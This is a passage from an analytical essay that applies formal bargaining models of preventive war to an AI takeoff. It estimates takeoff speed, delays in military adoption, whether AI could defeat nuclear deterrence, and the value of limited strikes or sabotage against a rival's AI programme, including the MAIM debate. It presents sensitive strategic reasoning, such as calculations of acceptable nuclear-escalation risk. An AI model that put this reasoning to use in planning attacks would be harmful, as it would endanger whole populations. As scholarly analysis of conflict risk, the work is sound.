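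Patell and Guest consider a different danger, that a state with a decisive advantage would trample its rivals. That danger arrives only with the shift, and a rival could escape it by winning a war beforehand. It therefore lowers the value of peace without reducing the weight the rival gives to the future. In the six-year case, the declining state could get 1,013 from peace, of which 470 came after the shift was complete. If it sees a 10 percent chance of losing all of that 470, peace is worth only 966, and it attacks. Patell and Guest think it more realistic that rivals would be unsure about being trampled than convinced of it, but being unsure is enough to cause an attack when a deal is this close to failing. An analyst who recorded this fear as a low δ would wrongly conclude that it makes an attack less likely.

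### When one state is more patient than the other

The calculations so far give both states the same δ, but a lower δ for the rising state can rule out peace. In the six-year case, peace was just possible, but only if the rising state gave up the entire stake for six years and received its share afterward. A rising state with a δ of 0.85 would refuse, because fighting at once is worth 267 to it, while six years of nothing followed by 76 a year is worth only 191. To keep it from fighting, the declining state would have to let it keep about 76 of the first year's 100. The most the declining state could get from peace would then fall from 1,013 to 937, less than the 1,000 it can expect from war.

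A settlement is easier to reach in the opposite case, when the rising state is patient and its rival is not. The rising state can make generous concessions now in return for more later, which is what its rival wants.

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, finds a similar effect when states bargain over territory that is itself a source of strength. Fearon had shown that states never fight in that setting if strength changes smoothly with territory. Chadefaux shows that this result holds only if the two states are equally patient. A patient declining state asks for a large share of the territory now to protect its future position. A patient rising state can agree, because it expects to win the territory back as it grows, but an impatient one won't give up that much now. If power depends steeply enough on territory, no division then satisfies both states. Spaniel and colleagues credit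 the political scientist David Edelstein with the same observation about preventive war in general, that the incentive is greatest when the declining state is patient and the rising state is impatient.

These types are hard to match to real governments. Chadefaux suggests that autocrats should be more patient than democratic leaders, which would make a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy the most dangerous pair. China and the United States would fit that description if the United States pulled ahead in AI. But Chadefaux warns that discount rates are not readily observable and that assigning them to types of regime is perilous. One reason, according to Spaniel and colleagues, is that autocrats differ. Stable autocrats face no term limits and less competition, but others face immediate threats to their rule and choose short-term benefits that leave them worse off in the long term,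 so regime type is a weak guide to how a particular leader would decide.

Unequal patience can also cause war when power isn't shifting, provided the war takes time. *Stall Wars* models a war in which each state holds some share of the disputed good during the fighting, and the winner takes all of it afterwards. Suppose a war would last five years and lower each side's payoff by 0.1 a year, out of a stake of 1. The stronger state has a δ of 0.96 and an 80 percent chance of winning, but would hold only 30 percent of the good during the war. The weaker state has a δ of 0.80 and would hold the other 70 percent.

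The stronger state gives weight to the years after the fighting, when it will probably have won, and won't settle for less than 69 percent of the good. The weaker state expects to lose, but it cares mostly about the next few years, when it would still hold most of the good, and it won't settle for less than 47 percent. The two demands total 116 percent, so no division satisfies both. If both states had a δ of 0.96, the weaker one would accept 27 percent and they could make a deal.

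Spaniel and colleagues find that this cause of war disappears if the fighting ends at once or never ends. It would therefore add little to the danger of a single strike that decided the outcome in a day. If the strike started a war lasting years, a weak and impatient government could have reason to keep fighting even though it expected to lose.

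## Turning an AI takeoff into a size and a duration

To apply the formulas to a takeoff, we need the rising state's chance of winning a war before the shift (p₀) and after it (p_T), and how long the shift takes (T). AI forecasts instead estimate how quickly AI research will speed up or when software will be able to do certain jobs, and nobody has measured how much either would change the odds in a war. To get from these forecasts to the formulas' inputs, we have to estimate how AI progress turns into new technology, how long new technology takes to become weapons in service, and how much those weapons would matter against a particular opponent.

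### How fast AI could improve itself

Forecasts of a fast takeoff usually depend on a feedback loop. AI systems do some of the work of AI research, which produces better AI systems, and these do more of the work. If the loop is strong enough to compress years of progress into months, researchers call the result an intelligence explosion.

AI already does some of the research that improves AI. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its coding agents finished, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13 to 35 percent (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026). OpenAI still describes humans as central to AI development (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

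Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, work out how fast progress would become once AI did all of the research. Write A for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra progress comes from extra labour, and β measures how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. With full automation, better software amounts to more researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β). Progress therefore keeps accelerating if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, and slows if r is below 1 because the growing difficulty of finding improvements outweighs the added labour.

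Chan and colleagues take their values from an earlier study by Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three fields of AI research and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so each doubling of A takes 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the recent pace for AI training efficiency, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

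The result is sensitive to r. The next table repeats the calculation for other values, with β held at 1.01.

| r | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 9 months | 13-fold |
| 1.39 (the average) | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.2 | 2.6 years | 90,000-fold |
| 1.07 | 7 years | more than 100-trillion-fold |

The last row uses an estimate from Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. At that value, software would have to improve so much before the pace increased tenfold that some physical limit would almost certainly stop it first. For two of Ho and Whitfill's three fields, the 90% interval also includes values below 1, at which there would be no explosion.

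Tadepalli asks whether an explosion would happen, not how long it would take, and drops the assumption that AI already does all the research. In his model, AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, or those tasks will slow everything else down. The computing power AI needs for each task must also fall quickly enough, or a fixed stock of chips will provide too little for each as AI takes on more tasks. Each requirement has its own return to research, which must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the spread of automation (95% interval 0.60–8.22) and 1.07 for the reduction in computing needs (0.45–2.52). Both exceed 1 in 49 percent of his simulations, so an explosion is about as likely as not. Much of the uncertainty comes from existing estimates of how fast efficiency is improving, which differ by a factor of ten.

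Neither calculation covers the possibility that research runs short of computing power for experiments. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this mixed. If useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest AI systems, software progress alone can't produce an explosion. However, researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests.

### The time needed for each round of improvement

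Taken literally, the 17-month calculation implies that software would become infinitely good after about 19 months. Researchers who work with such models expect them to break down before then. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* what is likely to break first.

He calls the time for one trip around the feedback loop the generation time. Infinite growth in a finite time requires infinitely many trips, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero. A toy model from 1985 illustrates this. Suppose computers take two years to double in speed, and the researchers who design them are programs that run on them. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. In reality, making a new generation of chips takes some minimum time however fast the designers think. If the generation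 time can't fall below that minimum, growth can still be extremely fast, but it can't become infinite in a finite time.

In Ord's examples, a loop takes seconds for software that improves the instructions and tools around an AI model, months for training a better model, and decades for developing a successor to today's chip-making machines. The fastest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower ones keep up.

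This makes the 17-month figure look too short. At ten times today's pace, software quality would double every two weeks. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more. If every improvement required a new three-month training run, each model would have to be about a hundred times better than its predecessor to keep that pace. Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, which takes less time, but nobody knows how much improvement this can produce.

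Ord thinks it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the research, settle at a much higher but steady rate, and then level off as it approached some ceiling. The time needed to reach a tenfold pace is therefore different from the length of the whole takeoff. Even a steady tenfold pace, with no explosion, would produce a decade of progress at the old rate every year.

Other forecasts describe technology as a whole. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which says that "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely" if nobody agrees to slow down. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, the median answer gave a 41–60% chance that the following argument is broadly correct: once AI does nearly all research, technological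 progress will become more than ten times as fast within five years. Earlier surveys going back to 2016 had similar results. The researchers answered before AI agents did a substantial share of the work at AI companies, so their answers are weak evidence about what they would expect today.

A takeoff could plausibly take from nine months to a decade after AI research becomes fully automatic, or it could stall. Better chips and more chip factories could add to the feedback, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes, but they depend on construction and manufacturing, which usually take years.

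### Why the shift in power may take longer

Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that armies don't become stronger the moment an AI system becomes more capable. If AI produced a brilliant design for drone swarms, people would still have to build the factories and set up production, and the armed forces would have to learn to use the weapon, with thousands of small decisions at each stage. The people making those decisions have conflicting interests and know different things, and better ideas don't change that. Fearon suspects that the greatest military benefit will go to whichever country makes its arms industry radically more efficient, and that doing so will depend more on its government and society than on its AI.

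Karl Mueller, in the same collection, assumes that broad integration into major economies and armed forces will take more than a few years after human-level AI arrives. Several national security leaders interviewed for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI staff, named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, compared an army that can't absorb AI to a man at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. None of them gives a measured estimate of the delay, and no historical technology is a close match, so any figure for it is an assumption.

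It would be a mistake simply to add the delay to the length of the takeoff. Suppose a takeoff lasts one year and every military application takes exactly five years to reach the armed forces. The rise in p then begins five years later than it otherwise would, but it still takes one year. A delay that is the same for everything postpones the shift without stretching it. The shift takes longer only if some gains arrive later than others:

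T = length of the takeoff + delay for the last gains − delay for the first gains

Delays probably differ a great deal. An intelligence agency might use better hacking software within weeks, but drones and sensors need factories, and submarines take many years to build. If the 17-month (1.4-year) takeoff produces its first military gains through cyber operations three months after it starts, and the last new weapons enter service five years after it ends, then T is 1.4 + 5 − 0.25, or about six years. If cyber operations account for nearly all of the military advantage, T may be little more than a year.

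The rival faces delays as well. Pruet and colleagues imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace. The United States would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines, and undersea sensing would already be fifty years beyond what planners expected at the end of that submarine's service life. A state that relies on such long-lived equipment may be unable to adapt in time, even if its opponent also needs years to build the new sensors.

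Another difficulty is that p may not rise steadily, which a single duration doesn't capture. Suppose again that the states start evenly matched, with δ at 0.96 and d at 0.2, and that p reaches 0.95 after eight years. If p rises in a straight line, peace is possible, because eight years is longer than the critical duration of 5.8. But if cyber operations take p to 0.85 in the first two years and the rest of the rise takes six more, war is unavoidable, because two years' discounting reduces 0.85 only to 0.78, which is above Krainin's threshold for war of 0.75. When most of the advantage comes early, we should check the condition year by year instead of relying on T.

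### From an AI lead to a change in p

Δ depends on how far ahead the rising state gets and how much that lead helps it win. Ord points out that a faster takeoff widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. Suppose the rival follows exactly the same path as the leader, six months later. At the recent pace, with a doubling every 4.5 months, the leader's software is about 2.5 times as good as the rival's. On the path that reaches a tenfold pace after 17 months, it is almost 40 times as good by the end.

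There is no established way to turn a factor of 40 into a probability of victory, and even the factor depends on the choice of scale. Ord gives the example of chess, where computer ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. The ratings are logarithmic, so the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

We can test how much this conversion matters with the formula behind chess ratings, in which the odds of winning equal the ratio of the players' strengths. Suppose the odds of winning a war equal the ratio of the two states' AI software quality, raised to a power m that represents how much AI matters to the outcome. If m is 0, software quality has no effect. If m is 1, a state whose software is twice as good has two-to-one odds of winning. The table assumes that the states are otherwise equal and that better software immediately leads to better weapons.

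| m | p with a 2.5-fold lead | p with a 40-fold lead | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.26 |

The same takeoff can shift power by anything from zero to about a quarter, depending on m, which nobody has measured. Between nuclear powers, m depends mainly on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence, and experts disagree sharply about that.

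### Could AI overcome nuclear deterrence?

Two widely read works take the possibility of an overwhelming advantage seriously. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) examines how rapid progress could turn even a small lead in AI into a decisive one. Pruet and colleagues summarize *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, as arguing that the prospect of one state's dominance would be an unacceptable threat to the others. Part of the case is the widening gap just described, since a state that compressed decades of military research into a few years would have weapons its rival had never planned for.

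For this to decide a war between nuclear powers, the leading state would have to prevent or survive retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes fears that AI might find an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers so that a first strike could destroy them all, or that it might make a leak-proof missile defence possible. Pruet and colleagues explain that undersea sensing particularly worries strategists because Russia and three NATO members rely on submarines that are hard to find. Metal hulls disturb the Earth's magnetic field, and superconducting sensors can detect very small disturbances, but these sensors are hard to use at sea because they need extreme cold. AI is starting to show promise in the search for materials that superconduct at higher temperatures, though researchers have confirmed no breakthrough.

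Fearon doubts that even superintelligence would make a disarming strike or a perfect defence possible. He starts from the fact that nuclear weapons let even a weak state threaten an enemy's cities directly, whereas a state previously had to defeat the enemy's army before it could destroy them. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Enormous economic growth from AI would not free a rival from this threat.

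A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads at practically the same moment. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of destroying each of ten hidden submarines, and the chances are independent, it has only a 35 percent chance of destroying all of them. At 99 percent for each submarine, the chance of destroying all ten rises to 90 percent, but with a hundred hidden targets at the same 99 percent, it falls to 37 percent. The defender can add targets fairly cheaply by building decoys. Fearon cites the analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data needed to tell real targets from false ones may be beyond any computer.

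The attacker also could not rehearse a disarming strike. Operators of an air traffic system can correct its faults because it runs every day, but a strike happens once, so its planners would have to rely on simulations built on untested assumptions. Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could produce a trustworthy estimate of its chance of success.

A cyberattack on the systems that control nuclear weapons might let an attacker disable the weapons without finding each one. One success could disable many weapons at once, so the calculation's independence assumption would be wrong. Fearon replies that states already keep these systems largely separate from outside networks and could separate them more strictly. He also expects disabling communications to work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

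He considers perfect defence even harder. Missiles that change course unpredictably can overwhelm a defence, especially in large numbers and among decoys. If missile defences became nearly perfect, a state could deliver bombs by underwater drone or smuggle them into the enemy's cities in advance. Russia is already developing a long-range nuclear torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

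Fearon admits that he can't rule out every imaginable capability. He has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of an enemy's leaders, though he adds that nuclear weapons might then be among the lesser problems. He objects that if people may assume any capability at all, they can justify any policy, including an immediate attack on all AI research.

Fearon's case is strongest where the attacker has to succeed against every weapon and the defender needs only a few of them to survive. But it depends on the defender reacting in time. He grants that AI could make a first strike against today's forces more likely to succeed, and that how well a state restores its deterrent would depend on its politics and organisation. A rival that put off these measures until a takeoff was under way could be vulnerable for some years. He thinks a deliberate strike in those years is unlikely, because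 it would still be a huge gamble for limited gains.

The dispute also concerns only one kind of war. Fearon expects AI to help armies seize or hold territory against opponents without nuclear weapons, and in some cases against nuclear powers when the territory is not vital to them. When nuclear powers fight over something vital, he compares the contest to an auction, in which the side willing to accept a higher risk of nuclear escalation can win despite a weaker army. A lead in AI might therefore raise p a lot in a war over a minor border region and hardly at all in a war for national survival. Analysts have to specify which war p refers to before they can estimate Δ.

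Fearon guesses that, even without nuclear weapons, advanced AI will mostly help defenders once several states have it, because attackers have to cross open ground and AI makes it easier to see and hit them. He allows for an exception if one side alone could block every intrusion into its own networks while disabling its enemy's communications.

Gradual improvement in AI can also shift power suddenly. In the submarine calculation with ten targets, raising the chance of destroying each one from 50 to 80 percent lifts the chance of complete success from 0.1 to 11 percent. Raising it from 90 to 99 percent lifts the chance of complete success from 35 to 90 percent. An opponent's deterrent could therefore seem secure through years of steady improvement in sensors and then weaken quickly. The same pattern delayed the war in the earlier example, where ten slow years were followed by a jump.

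### The declining state's beliefs

The declining state acts on its own estimate of p_T, so the model should use that estimate even if we could settle the technical dispute. If Fearon is right but Beijing or Washington is convinced he is wrong, the model should use the larger Δ.

Leaders will probably be unsure how large the shift will be. Suppose a declining state thinks AI will raise its rival's p to either 0.60, a modest gain, or 0.95, a decisive advantage. The states are evenly matched now, the shift takes a year, and δ is 0.96 and d is 0.2, as before. If the declining state is risk-neutral and will learn which value is right only after the shift, it can treat p as rising to the average of the two, weighted by how likely each is.

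If its rival offers the best deal it credibly can, the declining state attacks only if it thinks a decisive advantage is at least 52 percent likely. If the two states would instead split the savings from peace evenly after the shift, a probability of 16 percent is enough. In that case, a government could agree with most of Fearon's argument, put the chance that he is wrong at 20 percent, and still see a reason to fight.

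The rising state's beliefs matter too, because it makes the concessions. If it agrees with Fearon that the shift will be small, it will see little reason to compensate a rival for it. The theorems assume that both states know the same p, so they no longer guarantee the result when the two disagree. War can then also result from private information, which Fearon identified in 1995 as a cause of war.

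Estimates of a takeoff's size and duration could diverge widely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that governments can't count AI capability the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of it are imprecise. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

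Public statements are weak evidence of what leaders think. Donald Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests that he believes in a large Δ, but it may also be a slogan to promote investment. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach human-level AI first, because they expect to make better use of it afterwards. He adds that they might doubt Washington's ability to control AI developed by a private company. A government with these views would expect a much smaller shift than American forecasts of a decisive advantage imply.

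Beliefs about T matter in the same way. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state is less likely to attack if it believes it has time to respond. In their account, if AI improves gently as developers add resources, the trailing state loses more by attacking than by waiting. If AI improves abruptly, the trailing state may expect to suffer more from its rival's advantage than from a war. A state that can't tell which case it is in has to guess, and one that doesn't notice the takeoff won't see any shift in power to prevent.

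### Values for the calculations

The table gives values for a possible war between two nuclear powers, one of which leads in AI. The values of p₀ reflect rough parity, since no source estimates the odds of such a war. The low value of p_T corresponds to a gain in conventional and cyber warfare that leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and the high value to a decisive strategic advantage. All values of p_T represent beliefs a declining state might hold.

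The values of T come from the formula for delays, assuming the first military gains arrive three months after the takeoff begins. Any p₀ in the table can go with any p_T, so Δ ranges from 0.05 to 0.55.

| Input | Level | Value | Source or assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₀ | Low | 0.4 | Assumption: the rising state starts slightly weaker |
| p₀ | Middle | 0.5 | Assumption: the states start evenly matched |
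| p₀ | High | 0.6 | Assumption: the rising state is already somewhat stronger |
| p_T | Low | 0.65 | Assumption, in line with Fearon's argument in Kreps and colleagues |
| p_T | Middle | 0.8 | Assumption: halfway between the low and high values |
| p_T | High | 0.95 | Assumption, in line with the claim that AI would give a decisive advantage |
| T | Low | 1 year | Nine-month takeoff, from the formula in Chan and colleagues with r at 1.9; assumed delay of six months for the last gains |
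| T | Middle | 6 years | 17-month takeoff, from Chan and colleagues; assumed delay of five years for the last gains |
| T | High | 15 years | Assumed ten-year takeoff, suggested by MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress in a decade; assumed delay of five years for the last gains |

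## Estimating what an attack would cost and achieve

The models so far treat war as a single costly gamble in which the winner takes everything and the dispute ends. A government worried about a rival's AI would probably first consider something smaller, such as sabotage or a limited strike on the rival's programme. Such an attack costs much less than a war, but it may fail, and even if it works the rival can rebuild. To assess it, we need to estimate how likely it is to succeed, how long it would delay the shift in power, and how likely it is to escalate to all-out war.

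### What fighting has to change

Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, ask how fighting could solve a commitment problem. Destroying the opponent would solve it, but 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended short of total military victory. In those wars, both sides agreed to stop although they could have fought on. If the rising state still couldn't credibly promise restraint, the declining state had the same reason to fight as before, so a complete explanation of the war must include what the fighting changed.

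Leventoğlu and Slantchev model war as a series of battles, with the states able to negotiate before each one. A surprise attack is tempting in this model because it may defeat an unprepared opponent outright, and if it doesn't, both states will want to settle soon, so the victim can't credibly threaten a long war in response.

Suppose two states have 20 units between them, a battle destroys 2, and a surprise attack has a 30 percent chance of eliminating the opponent and capturing everything left. If both expect to settle after one battle, the amounts each could expect from attacking first add up to 1.3 × 18, or 23.4. That is more than 20, so no peaceful division can satisfy both. Once earlier battles have reduced the total to 8, the amounts add up to 1.3 × 6, or 7.8, and a peaceful division becomes possible. Fighting ends this commitment problem by destroying much of what made an attack attractive.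 Both states can finish worse off than if they had conceded the whole prize at the start.

A strike that only delays an AI project doesn't change much. When the delay ends, the rising state is again about to gain power and still can't credibly promise not to use it. The strike solves the problem only if something else changes during the delay, for example if the declining state catches up.

### What a limited strike is worth

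The following calculation is our own extension of Powell's model, not a published result. It assumes that the declining state makes the offers and so keeps everything the two states save by not fighting. It also assumes that the shift is one year away and that the declining state would lose more from all-out war than it could gain. M is the rising state's war value before the shift, and M′ is its war value afterwards.

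If nobody strikes, the rising state can wait a year and then secure M′, which is worth δM′ today. A successful strike postpones the shift by D years. The rising state then has to choose between fighting at once for M and waiting for something worth δ^(1+D)M′ today, and it can secure the larger of the two. Whatever it loses, the declining state gains. If the strike succeeds with probability q, and a failed strike leaves the shift on schedule, the declining state should be willing to pay any cost below

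q × [δM′ − max(M, δ^(1+D)M′)]

This cost covers everything the declining state loses by striking, including any retaliation.

Suppose p is about to rise from 0.5 to 0.8, with d at 0.4 and δ at 0.96. At that d, no jump in p could make all-out war unavoidable. The whole stream is worth 25 years of the stake, M is worth 7.5 and M′ is worth 12. The next table assumes a strike has an even chance of success.

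| Delay if the strike succeeds | Highest cost worth paying, in years' worth of the stake |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.45 |
| 5 years | 1.1 |
| Permanent | 2.0 |

An all-out war would destroy 10 units of value. A declining state that would never start such a war could still have good reason to order a strike in which it would lose 1 unit.

A delay benefits the declining state by sparing it concessions. It must leave the rising state 0.48 of the stake every year after the shift, but it can leave nothing before then because the rising state does better by waiting than by fighting. Two more years without concessions are worth 0.90 today, and an even chance of getting them is worth 0.45. Extending the delay beyond about ten and a half years adds nothing, because the rising state would rather fight than wait that long, so the declining state would have to start making concessions sooner.

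The rising state can't prevent the strike by offering concessions, because the declining state already receives the entire stake in the year before the shift and has no reason to believe a promise of more later. So the commitment problem can produce a limited attack even where war would be too destructive for Powell's or Krainin's condition to hold.

A larger shift in power makes permanent prevention much more valuable but adds little to the value of a short delay. If p were about to rise to 0.95 instead of 0.8, the value of permanent prevention would increase from 2.0 to 3.1, and the value of a two-year delay would increase from 0.45 to 0.54.

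These figures assume that the declining state makes no progress during the delay. A state two years behind might use a two-year delay to catch up, which would make the delay worth as much as permanent prevention. Delaney similarly suggests in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China could catch up while the United States spent time and money defending its AI projects. But he also notes that a state confident that it will follow closely behind the leader has less reason to attack. The incentive to attack may be strongest for a state that expects to fall far behind if it does nothing but thinks it could catch up with a little more time.

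### The risk of escalation

A limited strike may escalate to all-out war. In the example, the declining state can expect 13.5 from peace without a strike and 7.5 from all-out war, so escalation would leave it about 6 worse off. Even if the strike had no other drawback, the declining state should order it only if the risk of all-out war were below 7 percent for a two-year delay, 15 percent for a five-year delay, or 25 percent for permanent prevention.

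Nuclear war would destroy far more than 40 percent of what is at stake. Suppose it would destroy 90 percent, and that AI is about to raise p from 0.5 to 0.95. If a war after the shift would be just as destructive, the rising state could gain little by fighting, so its new strength would hardly improve its bargaining position. A two-year delay then justifies a risk of all-out war of only 0.4 percent, and permanent prevention justifies 2.3 percent.

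The result is very different if AI would let the rising state fight while losing only 5 percent of what is at stake, for instance by disarming its opponent. The declining state would then expect to keep so little in peace that it should accept a 29 percent risk of nuclear war for an even chance of a two-year delay, and an 83 percent risk for an even chance of permanent prevention. Its decision therefore depends on whether its leaders believe that AI will overcome nuclear deterrence.

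This helps to explain why *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons both for and against expecting an attack. The paper finds it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an apparently harmless activity, and doubts that an attack would eliminate the rival's AI programme. Leaders who saw AI research as harmless would resemble those in the first nuclear case. The paper's counterexample, the Cuban missile crisis, is closer to the second case, because American leaders thought the coming change intolerable.

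A war that began for another reason would also lower the threshold for attacking AI facilities, because an attack would add less to the risk of escalation once the two powers were already fighting. Such a war could start over Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Delaney likewise thinks attacks on AI facilities would seem less outlandish after hostilities had broken out over Taiwan.

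### Burdette and Demelash's four variables

Burdette and Demelash, writing for the American research organisation RAND, use political analysis instead of a formal model to study the question. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables from a later version of their study. These variables correspond fairly closely to the inputs used here.

| Variable | Corresponding inputs |
|---|---|
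| Characteristics of the expected shift in power | Δ and T |
| Effectiveness of preventive strategies | q and D |
| Costs of preventive strategies | Cost of the strike, including the risk of escalation |
| Perceived inevitability of conflict with the rival | What the declining state expects from peace after the shift |

The danger of preventive war is greatest if leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind may feel it has time to catch up. How long a lead lasts matters less in the basic models, because a rising state could fight at the peak of its advantage, so even a brief lead would give it a strong threat. In practice, a war takes time to prepare and win, so a short lead is less useful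 than the models imply.

How effective an attack would be depends partly on how developers build advanced AI. A programme that relies on a few very large data centres is more vulnerable than one spread over many sites. The cost of an attack depends mainly on whether the attacker can avoid a general war.

The fourth variable covers both the fear of invasion and the excessive demands a stronger rival might make. Fearon emphasised the loss from these demands, which the formula represents as what the declining state has to concede each year after the shift. A government that expects a stronger rival to be moderate would value preventing the shift less.

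*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version, applies the framework to three scenarios. It concludes that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The monopolist is the declining state here because its rival is about to catch up.

The limited-strike formula doesn't produce this difference by itself. Suppose the monopolist has an 80 percent chance of winning a war now but will have only a 50 percent chance once its rival has comparable AI. With the other inputs unchanged, permanently preventing that decline is worth 2.1, almost the same as the 2.0 in the original example. The difference could come from the attack itself, because a monopolist could use its AI to plan and carry it out, and its weaker rival might be less able to retaliate. If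 these advantages raised the attack's chance of success from 50 to 90 percent, permanent prevention would be worth 3.8, and the attack would probably cost less.

Patell and Guest place this work at the low end of views on how likely preventive conflict is. They put *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, at the high end. It predicts that states will sabotage any rival that tries to race ahead.

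### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, under which each of two nuclear powers refrains from attacking because the other could destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that bids for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to disable the project, which should discourage it from trying.

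In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney reconstruct the argument with the United States in the lead. In their version, superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would let the first country to develop it dominate the world. China would rather risk war than accept American domination, and the United States would rather limit its AI development than fight China. The two should therefore settle into a stable peace in which neither races ahead. The proposal is both a prediction and a recommendation, and the objections below mostly concern the prediction.

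One objection is that the attack wouldn't achieve enough. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr restates a critique he wrote with Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, arguing that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a state could rebuild destroyed data centres or continue its work elsewhere. In his later review of the debate, Delaney gives the reply that computing power is still highly concentrated and that protecting it would be slow and expensive.

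An attacker doesn't have to destroy everything to cause a delay, so Mazarr's objection is weaker against an attempt to buy time. But by the formula above, an even chance of a six-month delay is worth only 0.12 of a year's stake, and the declining state shouldn't accept more than a 2 percent risk of all-out war to get it. The attack makes sense only if the attacker can catch up in those six months or fears a far larger loss than the example assumes.

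A second dispute is about credibility. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state threatened with sabotage can deter it. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with sole access to superintelligence could completely dominate its rivals, who could not trust its promises to use it peacefully. Rivals would therefore see the project as an imminent threat to their existence. The two sides disagree mainly about how bad China would expect peace to be after the shift. In the nuclear calculation, changing that expectation raised the acceptable risk for a two-year delay from 0.4 to 29 percent.

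It is also unclear what would trigger an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, and Wildeford and Delaney expect a state to advance in steps too small to justify a response. A commenter on their article who defends the proposal suggests one threshold, a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, and expects this stage to last months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. But AI is taking over this research step by step, so governments could easily disagree about when it was fully automated.

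Delaney considers even this boundary fuzzy but argues that a threat can work without a precise one. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, and it would probably behave more aggressively if it knew that none would. An attacker could also start with minor sabotage, which would show its limits and leave time to negotiate. This would make a sudden war less likely, but it would also warn the rising state to protect its project.

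Mazarr considers instability the worst problem. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. Each would watch the other's AI development "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and a misreading could start a war. Critics also doubt that states could observe one another's progress well enough. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) discusses this objection.

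Mazarr's objections that the threat of attack isn't credible and that it would make states quick to attack can both hold if leaders think an attack might work today but won't work for much longer. Mazarr notes that a state which reached superintelligence before its rival struck could block the attack. The rival would therefore have to attack early, on weak evidence, or lose the option.

He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no one would gain absolute dominance at any single moment. If he is right, T is long and Δ builds up slowly, so there is little reason for a desperate attack. He accepts that a single profound threshold, or even a mistaken belief in one, could change this.

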